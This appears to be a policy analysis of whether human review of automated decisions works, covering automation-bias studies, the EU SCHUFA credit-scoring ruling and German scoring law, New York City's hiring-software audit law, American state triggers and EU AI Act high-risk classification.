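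Training people to use AI may not stop them from following its wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group saw correct chatbot advice on six written cases, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic scores were 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

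In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most relevant study for European law because it tested professionals on the kinds of decision that the rules cover. About 1,400 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair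 system were less biased by gender, though participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system's advice.

These studies are short exercises with simulated stakes, and people may take more care over a real loan or a real patient. But participants did not have 234 clients waiting, a workload that could leave less time to check each recommendation. Some of the studies also included far more wrong advice than a working system would give, and reviewers who see an error once in a thousand cases will probably watch less closely than those who see one every other case.

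### Whether to require review at all

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that requiring it can make matters worse, because the requirement reassures the public about a flawed system and lets the agency and the vendor blame the clerk who approved the result. Green proposes that an agency show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works in tests, then submit both to democratic review before using the algorithm.

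The argument is stronger against a rule like Article 22, where adding a reviewer also removes other safeguards. How far it counts against human review in general depends on what would happen without the requirement. Green is right that the requirement does harm if an agency would drop a bad system once it could no longer point to a reviewer. But if the agency would run the same system without one, even a poor reviewer might catch a few errors. Lazcoz and de Hert agree that human intervention is not enough alone, but they would keep it and have organisations assess before and during use whether it is working. Either approach requires evidence that a small employer would struggle to produce alone.

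Human review does help in some settings. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. Adding a reviewer who is worse at the task than the system is therefore a doubtful way to improve its decisions, though review may still be useful to someone who wants to contest a decision.

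Reviewers also do better when they have information that the system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool to show some wrong risk scores to the staff who screened calls about possible abuse. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records. By contrast, two of Cigna's doctors said that the claims the company's doctors received lacked even the patient's race and gender.

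Making reviewers think before they see the AI's answer also seems to help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that, for example, made people commit to a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a firm that chooses its review screen by staff preference may well end up with the one that helps staff catch the fewest errors.

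## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself a decision

A company can also try to stay outside Article 22 by splitting a decision with another company. One firm calculates a score automatically, and staff at the other make the decision and are at least formally free to depart from the score. Neither firm seems to make a solely automated decision, although the customer may get the same result as if one bank had automated everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) restricted this tactic in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

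### The refused loan

In July 2018 a woman known in the court papers as OQ applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as a high risk, and the bank refused. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA calculates a score by matching a person with others who have similar characteristics and estimating the chance of repayment from how those others behaved.

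OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, so she challenged the decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

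In October 2021 that court referred two questions to the CJEU. The first was whether calculating a score is already a solely automated decision if the lender that receives the score draws strongly on it. The second, which arose only if the answer was no, was whether German law may set its own conditions for scoring, as section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act did. The CJEU answered yes to the first question, so it did not answer the second.

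### Why the score counted as a decision

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) follows the conditions of Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure", and the judges thought the word broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The judges also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. A score that plays such a determining role significantly affects the borrower, even though SCHUFA itself does not refuse the loan.

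The judges also worried about circumvention. If scoring only counted as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would not have to explain its logic. The bank might have to explain, but it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Splitting the work this way would leave the borrower with no one who was both required and able to explain it.

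The ruling also makes a token human review at the bank less useful to the agency. When the score is itself the decision, a bank employee who later approves the refusal adds no human involvement to the scoring. The bank's refusal is a separate decision, and the usual test of human involvement still applies to it. The judges also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This largely settles the old argument about whether the article gives people only a right to object.

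### How strong is "strongly"?

The resulting test is whether the third party "draws strongly" on the score. The judgment also uses the phrase "determining role", and the German version uses *maßgeblich*, which can mean anything from "significantly" to "decisively". The judges did not have to choose, because the Wiesbaden court had written strong reliance into its question. Eleven days later, Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the ruling leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

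A lender's natural defence is that the score is only one factor among several, which can be true even if the lender applies a rigid cut-off. Suppose lender A receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them with scores below 90%. It refuses all 2,000, and also refuses 1,600 of the other 8,000 because of low income or heavy debts. Almost half of its refusals have nothing to do with the score, but the score alone ruled out every applicant below 90%.

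Lender B says that it has no cut-off and weighs the score against everything else. A high refusal rate among its low scorers would not disprove this, since people with low scores often have low incomes and missed payments too. The informative cases are low scorers whose income, debts and payment record would have been good enough with a better score. For those applicants,

effect of the score = refusal rate below 90% − refusal rate of similar applicants just above 90%.

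Say each lender has 400 such low scorers, and each refuses 10% of similar people just above the line. Lender A refuses all 400, so the effect is 90 percentage points. If lender B really weighs the score, it might refuse 160 of them, an effect of 30 points, and the people it accepted would tend to have higher incomes or better security. If it refuses 390, the effect is 87.5 points, and lender B has a cut-off whatever its lending manual says. (These numbers are invented. A small lender may not have enough comparable applicants to do this well.)

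Ninety points surely counts as drawing strongly on the score, but it is much less clear that 30 points would. Even at 30 points, about 120 of the 400 people lost a loan because of their score, although the lender does not refuse low scorers in almost all cases. So it matters a lot whether a court looks at the lender's general practice or at one person's refusal. A lender could also exploit the words "almost all" by approving a small share of low scorers while letting the score decide most of the other cases.

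### National courts disagree about the proof

The Munich Higher Regional Court (OLG München) took a narrow view in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), a notice that it intended to dismiss an appeal. The claimant wanted to stop a credit agency from scoring him automatically at all. The court said that judges must examine reliance on the score case by case, and that the claimant had to prove it. It also doubted that most loan decisions depend on the score, because German credit law requires lenders to consider other things, such as income and assets.

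That last argument is weak. A legal duty to consider income does not show that lenders let a good income outweigh a bad score, and lender A considers income too. The court's ruling on the man's own claim was better supported, because he wanted a general ban and had not described any refused contract in detail. Another panel of the court reached a similar result that July, in OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025).

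The Munich court also suggested that an agency could stay outside the ruling by having its customers promise by contract not to base a refusal exclusively on a poor score and to give real weight to other factors. The clause would do some good if lenders changed their practice as a result. But it is easy to add, and a lender could sign it and go on refusing the same people. The clause would then be much like a token reviewer's job description, which describes a safeguard that doesn't operate in practice. Figures on refusals would be far better evidence of how lenders use the score than the promise.

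OQ's own case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in her favour on 19 November 2025. (The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) gives 19 December, which is also the date of the court's press release.) TeamBank had argued that the score was one factor among many, but PPC Land reports that the court found the bank's reliance on it sufficient whether or not other factors played a part. TeamBank requested the score for every application and used a special scorecard that drew on the bank's own past defaults. A bank that has a score tailored to it presumably intends to use it. This is decent evidence that the score mattered, though comparing refusals would measure its effect more directly.

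Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set a stricter test in June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. A lower court ruled that he was entitled to an explanation because a poor score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. The higher court overturned the judgment, requiring findings that the company had made a concrete decision about this man, that it had drawn strongly on the score, and that the effect on him was significant.

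People usually know that a company has refused them, so it is reasonable to require claimants to point to a concrete decision. The reason for the refusal is harder to establish. The Munich court thought that a claimant could easily call the responsible bank employee as a witness, but an employee can sincerely remember weighing everything even when the bank's records, which the claimant doesn't have, show that nobody with such a score ever got a loan.

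Claims about particular refusals can succeed. The Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man who could not get rental and insurance contracts because of his score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. The CJEU may also have a chance to refine its test. Kellner and Legath's *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (2025) reports a further reference on credit scoring under Article 22.

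### What the agency must explain

A duty to explain a credit score is of little use if the explanation can be vague. The CJEU addressed this problem in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had already found that the agency owed the customer an explanation, but it was unclear what the explanation had to contain. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Vienna administrative court thought it should include the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the specific values used in it.

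The CJEU concentrated on whether the customer could understand and challenge the result. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that customers can see which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

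The Wiesbaden court applied this to OQ's case. SCHUFA may keep its formula secret, but it must tell her which data it used, rank the factors by influence, and explain how changes in her data would have altered the score. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. The Hessian commissioner must make SCHUFA comply but may choose how. The judgment came more than seven years after the refusal, and the court allowed an appeal.

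An explanation of the score still covers only part of a decision split between the scoring agency and the lender. A borrower might learn that opening two new accounts lowered the score by three points, but they would need information from the lender to know whether the loan was refused because of those points.

### When duties depend on the customer's conduct

Nathan Genicot welcomed the SCHUFA ruling in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) but saw a practical problem with it. The same score counts as a decision at a bank that uses it as a cut-off but not at one that treats it as one consideration among many, so the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. Yet some of these duties, such as telling people about automated decisions, arise before any customer has used the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit score as a decision, and pointed to US law, which requires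 agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them regardless of how buyers use the scores.

The CJEU's reasoning partly answers this objection. Somebody has to be accountable for the score, and only the agency knows how it was produced. Agencies also know more about their customers' conduct than the objection implies. SCHUFA's customers regularly report credit enquiries and loans to it, as OLG München describes, so SCHUFA could check how often enquiries with low scores lead to a contract at each bank. This would be a rough guide, since applicants also withdraw or borrow elsewhere and SCHUFA may not know their incomes, but it could show which banks almost never lend below a certain score.

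The objection is stronger for a small agency that gets few reports from its customers, or for scores used for very different purposes, such as lending and renting. Under Genicot's blanket rule, such an agency would not have to guess how heavily its customers rely on its scores, and lenders and agencies would gain less by describing that reliance as weak. But the rule would also impose the same duties on scores that have hardly any influence.

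### Germany's new scoring rule

German law has since moved some way towards a blanket rule. After the CJEU's ruling, a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, so SCHUFA needed one. It has no contract with the borrower, which left national law as the obvious alternative. But section 31 regulated the "use" of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this covered creating them, though the Munich court found that doubt unconvincing. A 2024 draft in the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed a new section 37a to address the problem. The draft stalled when the government collapsed, and parliament adopted a largely similar text on 17 April 2026, according to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament. The final act is published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge*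 (2026).

The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) covers anyone who creates or uses a score to decide about a contract, and its wording contains no test of how strongly the lender relies on it. Parliament's legal affairs committee chose 20 November 2026 as the starting date, to give companies time to adapt. The rule permits automated scoring on conditions:

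- The score may not use sensitive data, age, sex, name, social network data, bank account payments or addresses.
- The agency must, on request, disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, what the score means and who received it.
- People may contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a human decide.

The ban on addresses closes an older loophole. Section 31 had prohibited scores that used "exclusively" address data, so an agency could in principle escape the ban by adding one other variable, however little it changed the result. The committee acknowledges this loophole in its report. The word "solely" in Article 22 has the same weakness, since a company could in principle avoid the article by adding a human to the process, however little that person changed the result.

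Whether a lender relies "strongly" on a score can still matter. The committee's reasons limit the right to a human decision to Article 22 decisions that the firm itself takes, so a lender could try to escape that duty by saying that its staff weigh the score. It is also disputed whether Germany may regulate scores that lenders rely on less strongly at all. The Wiesbaden court noted in its reference that the GDPR leaves member states little room to set extra conditions on scoring that is not an Article 22 decision. If that is right, an agency might challenge the new rule by showing that its customers do not rely strongly on its scores. *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), by the rival agency CRIF, calls parts of the earlier draft contrary to EU law, while SCHUFA's *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung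 genutzten Daten* (2024) describes section 37a as a secure legal framework.

The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established fraud checks. The committee answered in its reasons that separate fraud checks, such as automatic address matching in online shops, fall outside the rule. That protects useful checks but also creates a new line between predicting that a customer will not pay and suspecting that they do not intend to. The far-right AfD party's concern in committee was that borrowers would consent to the use of the banned data in return for better terms, because the exception for explicit consent remains.

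The committee estimates that the rule affects about a dozen companies and will bring some 20,000 challenges a year. At 15 minutes each, handling them would cost about €170,000 in total. That is a small burden for an industry in which SCHUFA alone answers around 320,000 enquiries a day. However, the 15 minutes include collecting the data and drafting a reply, which leaves little time to reconsider a case.

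Meanwhile, on 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score with 12 published criteria in place of about 250 data points, and a free account in which people can see it (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). Consumers and companies now see the same number, whereas consumers previously received a general score that differed from the ones lenders used. About a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched by March, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. A lender that switches can still rely on the score as much as before. Lender A could replace its 90% cut-off with one in points and refuse much the same people, though they could now see the same score as the lender.

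## New York City's hiring law and employers who decide whether it covers them

Credit agencies' duties under the SCHUFA ruling depend on how heavily lenders rely on a score, and a court can examine that reliance. Whether New York City's law on hiring software covers an employer also depends on how heavily the employer relies on a score, but in practice employers judge this themselves and rarely have to justify their answer.

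New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, regulates "automated employment decision tools". The city's Administrative Code defines these as software built with machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods that gives a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The software counts only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

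The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. But a federal regulator or a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence against the employer.

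### When a tool "substantially assists"

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the rules that implement it. Under those rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion if the employer does any one of the following:

1. relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
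3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) objected that the city's draft rules were narrower than the law. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* explained that this mattered because most of these tools sort and score applicants before a human makes the final decision. Rules that covered only tools that replace human judgement entirely or predominantly would miss much of the market. The objection still seems to fit the final version, because a tool whose output is one equal factor among several in a recruiter's decision meets none of the three tests.

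Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a formula in which the tool's score counts for 40%, and an interview and work experience count for 30% each. The law applies because the tool's score has the most weight. If the employer changes all three weights to one third, the law no longer applies, even though the tool and any bias it has are unchanged. An applicant who gets 20 out of 100 from the tool and 80 on each of the other criteria would total 56 under the first formula and 60 under the second. If the employer makes offers only to people above 65, that applicant would be rejected under both formulas.

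The employer may not need to change the formula. It could merge the interview and work experience into one criterion called "human assessment", worth 60%. Every applicant's total would stay the same, but the tool's 40% would no longer be the largest weight. An inspector might well reject this, but the three tests do not say what counts as one criterion.

A stated weight can also be a poor guide to influence. Interviewers often give most people similar marks, while software may spread them widely. Say the tool's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the other two criteria have one of 5 points each. If the three vary independently and have equal weights, the tool's share of the variation in applicants' totals is

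25² / (25² + 5² + 5²) = 625/675, or about 93%.

An applicant's place in the ranking would then depend almost entirely on a tool that is formally no more important than the interview. The city could discover this from an employer's records, but it would first have to know the employer had such a tool.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would. The employers were drawn at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates and large internship providers. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether anything had been missed.

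The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The original list included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so 5% may overstate how common posting was. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The study does not show how many of the 95% of employers without a visible audit were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot tell a firm that breaks the rule from one that the rule does not cover. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. An employer with no visible audit might not use hiring software at all. It might use a tool but give it too little weight for the law to apply, or it might have posted its audit somewhere that half an hour of searching didn't reveal. Less innocently, it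 might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor while using the tool, or have decided not to publish an unfavourable audit.

A violation rate needs a denominator, which is the number of employers the law covers. Call it k, and assume that the law covers all 14 employers that posted an audit. Then

share of covered employers with no visible audit = (k − 14) / k.

If the law covers 20 of the 267 employers, the share is 30%. If it covers 140, the share is 90%, and if it covers all of them, 95%. The students could not observe k, because it depends on how each employer weighs its tool internally. (Even with k, the result would be too high if the students overlooked some audits.)

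Of the 26 employers that replied when asked, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. These answers did not help much, because an employer could truthfully say this if it had no hiring software or if it had set the tool's weight at one third. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on software, but that does not by itself exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that has the most weight.

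The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. The 13 different reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool. If employers mostly publish good results, the public record makes hiring software look fairer than it is.

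Wright and colleagues think that withholding a bad audit can be financially safer than publishing it. One violation a day at the highest rate would cost $547,500 a year, and they argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. The case they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, does not really support this, because the employer settled for $365,000. But an employer pays the city's fine only if the city catches it, whereas any rejected applicant's lawyer can find a published ratio of 0.7, so I think the argument probably holds. If it does, the employers with the worst tools have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not cover them.

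One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This keeps the company outside the threshold, but it is not threshold gaming, because not using a tool also avoids the risk that the tool is biased. Applicants may not be better off, since the people who screen them instead may also be biased, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human screeners. Too few employers replied to show how many others did the same.

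### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

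The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how the companies had posted the results.

Those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the disagreement over whether there was one problem or 17 is about employers that accepted that the law covered them. Neither count provides much evidence about the far larger group that had published nothing, although the Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other possible users of these tools.

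The city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it did not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

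That last point is weak because, under null compliance, there would be little evidence of violations whether they were common or rare. Complaints are unlikely to provide that evidence, since a rejected applicant can't see whether the employer weighted the score at 40% or 33%. The city could settle the question with a demonstration of the tool and the employer's records of how it ranks people, but it would first have to pick an employer to investigate. Sources disagree about whether it can do this on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the city rarely uses it.

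Wright and colleagues suggest removing most of this discretion by covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by giving the score less weight. The researchers acknowledge that the present rule may encourage some employers to rely less on their tools, and that this incentive would disappear if an employer that barely looked at a score needed the same audit as one that followed it blindly.

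### Triggers in other American rules

Other states have tried different wording. California's regulations on automated decision-making under its consumer privacy law and Colorado's new law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different.

California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European test of meaningful human involvement, and an employer could satisfy it on paper in the same ways.

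The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) can cover an employer even when a person makes the final decision. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. The output must be more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Human review is mainly a remedy, which someone who gets an unfavourable decision can request to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

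The law replaces a 2024 Colorado statute that never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new version drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Companies must instead notify people in advance, explain unfavourable decisions and let people correct their data. Because these duties are lighter, companies have less reason to stay outside the law.

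The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions of "negligible" in August. Under the strict definition, a factor is negligible only if its effect on the outcome is trivial. The lenient definition includes anything short of a "substantial factor", and a score may count as negligible if other information played a significantly larger role. A score worth 10% beside an interview worth 90% would probably be covered under the strict definition but not under the lenient one.

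Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect in October 2027, uses both phrases. It covers employment tools whose output is "a substantial factor used to materially influence" a decision, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That presumably excludes some tools with a small but real effect. A narrower test would cover a tool only if it is the "controlling" factor, which in ordinary language means that it more or less settles the outcome. California's Assembly Bill 331, proposed in 2023 but never enacted, would have applied to tools designed to make important decisions or to be a controlling factor in them.

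The table applies these triggers to five ways of using the same hiring tool. It is based on a plausible reading of the wording, since the California and Colorado rules have not yet taken effect.

| Arrangement | New York City | California | Colorado | "Controlling" factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter approves the tool's rejections without reading the files | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
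| Score counts 40%, two other criteria 30% each; recruiter studies every file | Covered | Outside | Covered | Probably outside |
| Score and two other criteria count one third each; recruiter studies every file | Outside | Outside | Covered if strict, unclear if lenient | Outside |
| Recruiter records a decision before seeing the score and keeps to it | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |
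| Tool writes a summary with no score; recruiter reads only the summary | Probably outside | Unclear | Depends on the summary | Unclear |

New York is the only one of the four that clearly treats the second and third arrangements differently, although the weight of one score differs by less than seven percentage points between them. California exempts both if the recruiter genuinely reviews the tool's output. That is defensible if careful reviewers catch the tool's mistakes, but the evidence on how people treat automated recommendations suggests many won't.

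### How an employer could leave Colorado's law

Both Colorado versions presume that a score materially influenced a decision about a candidate if the score was about that candidate, the recruiter saw it before or while deciding, and the decision matched it. The employer can then present evidence to the contrary, which under the strict version might be a record showing that the recruiter reached an independent judgement before seeing the score. Such a record is fairly hard to fake if the software stores the time of each step, and the procedure it documents reduces the tool's influence.

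The lenient version accepts weaker evidence. An employer can point to a knowledgeable recruiter with authority to decide, who analysed substantial other information consistent with the outcome. But a recruiter who sees a low score and then searches the résumé for reasons to reject the applicant could produce much the same evidence, because most résumés contain something that would justify a rejection.

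Businesses object to the presumption for a different reason. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to narrow the version in its October draft to match the statute. The presumption does pose a problem, because good recruiters and good software will often agree. If each independently makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, they will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A recruiter who glanced at every score and ignored it would still trigger the presumption in most decisions. The employer could rebut it, but would need to keep records to do so.

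Crenshaw also complained that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is too vague for businesses to plan around. It might be just as unhelpful to an employer that has deliberately merged two criteria to escape a rule, since it leaves open whether that would count as egregious.

An employer can split a decision with another company, as lenders and credit agencies do. Colorado also asks in its notice who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the tool and the employer relies on the result. If neither the law nor the final rules answer that clearly, each company could claim the other is responsible.

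The exclusion in the last row of the table may become the most important one as employers replace scores with written summaries. Colorado's law excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But a language model can write "outstanding match" about one applicant and "limited relevant experience" about another, and a recruiter with 300 applications will probably treat those phrases much like scores of 9 and 3. The proposed rules partly address this by treating any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, which can trigger the presumption. A summary could still favour one applicant without stating an opinion, by listing all of that applicant's achievements and only half of another's.

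## Providers who classify their own systems as not high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets the provider of an AI system make the first judgement, before the sale, about whether the system is high-risk. If the provider claims one of the Act's exemptions, it must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. New York's hiring law also leaves the first judgement to the company, but an employer that thinks the law does not cover it does not have to disclose that view.

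The main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so there is no enforcement record to examine. The best guide to how the threshold will work is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The deadline for the guidelines was 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), but the draft came out more than three months later, on 19 May. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the national market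 surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will probably use them as a starting point.

### Two routes into the category

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Examples include medical devices and lifts. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The list of uses is exhaustive, so a system can operate in one of these areas and still fall outside the category if its particular use is not listed.

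Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the product route to high-risk classification in July 2026. Under its new definition, a safety component is one whose intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance, efficiency or convenience does not count.

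An AI controller that adjusts the burner in a gas boiler would count as a safety component if a fault in it could fill a kitchen with carbon monoxide, even if its maker described it as a fuel-saving feature and never mentioned safety. This is because the Act's definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The maker could still avoid the category by adding an independent sensor that shuts off the gas, but that would not be threshold gaming because it would really reduce the risk.

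The same definition applies to the Annex III area of critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in services such as water and electricity supply. The listed uses in hiring, lending and education do not depend on what happens when the system goes wrong, so the provider's stated purpose matters much more for those uses.

### The purpose that the provider states

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. A use outside that purpose is misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it. Two copies of the same program can therefore be classified differently, one as high-risk and the other not, because their providers describe them differently.

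A provider can also avoid the high-risk category by slightly changing a system's scope. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not assessing a company's. According to the European Commission, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a person if it uses only business data. But a self-employed plumber's business and household finances may be much the same, so a provider could drop the household data, keep the business account data, and still refuse credit to largely the same plumbers.

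According to the European Commission, a provider cannot keep a system out of Annex III by forbidding the listed uses in its terms of service if its examples, presentation or positioning promote those uses. For example, a system is high-risk if its provider rules out recruitment in the terms but shows the product ranking applicants on its website. Any limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. If a provider presents its system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

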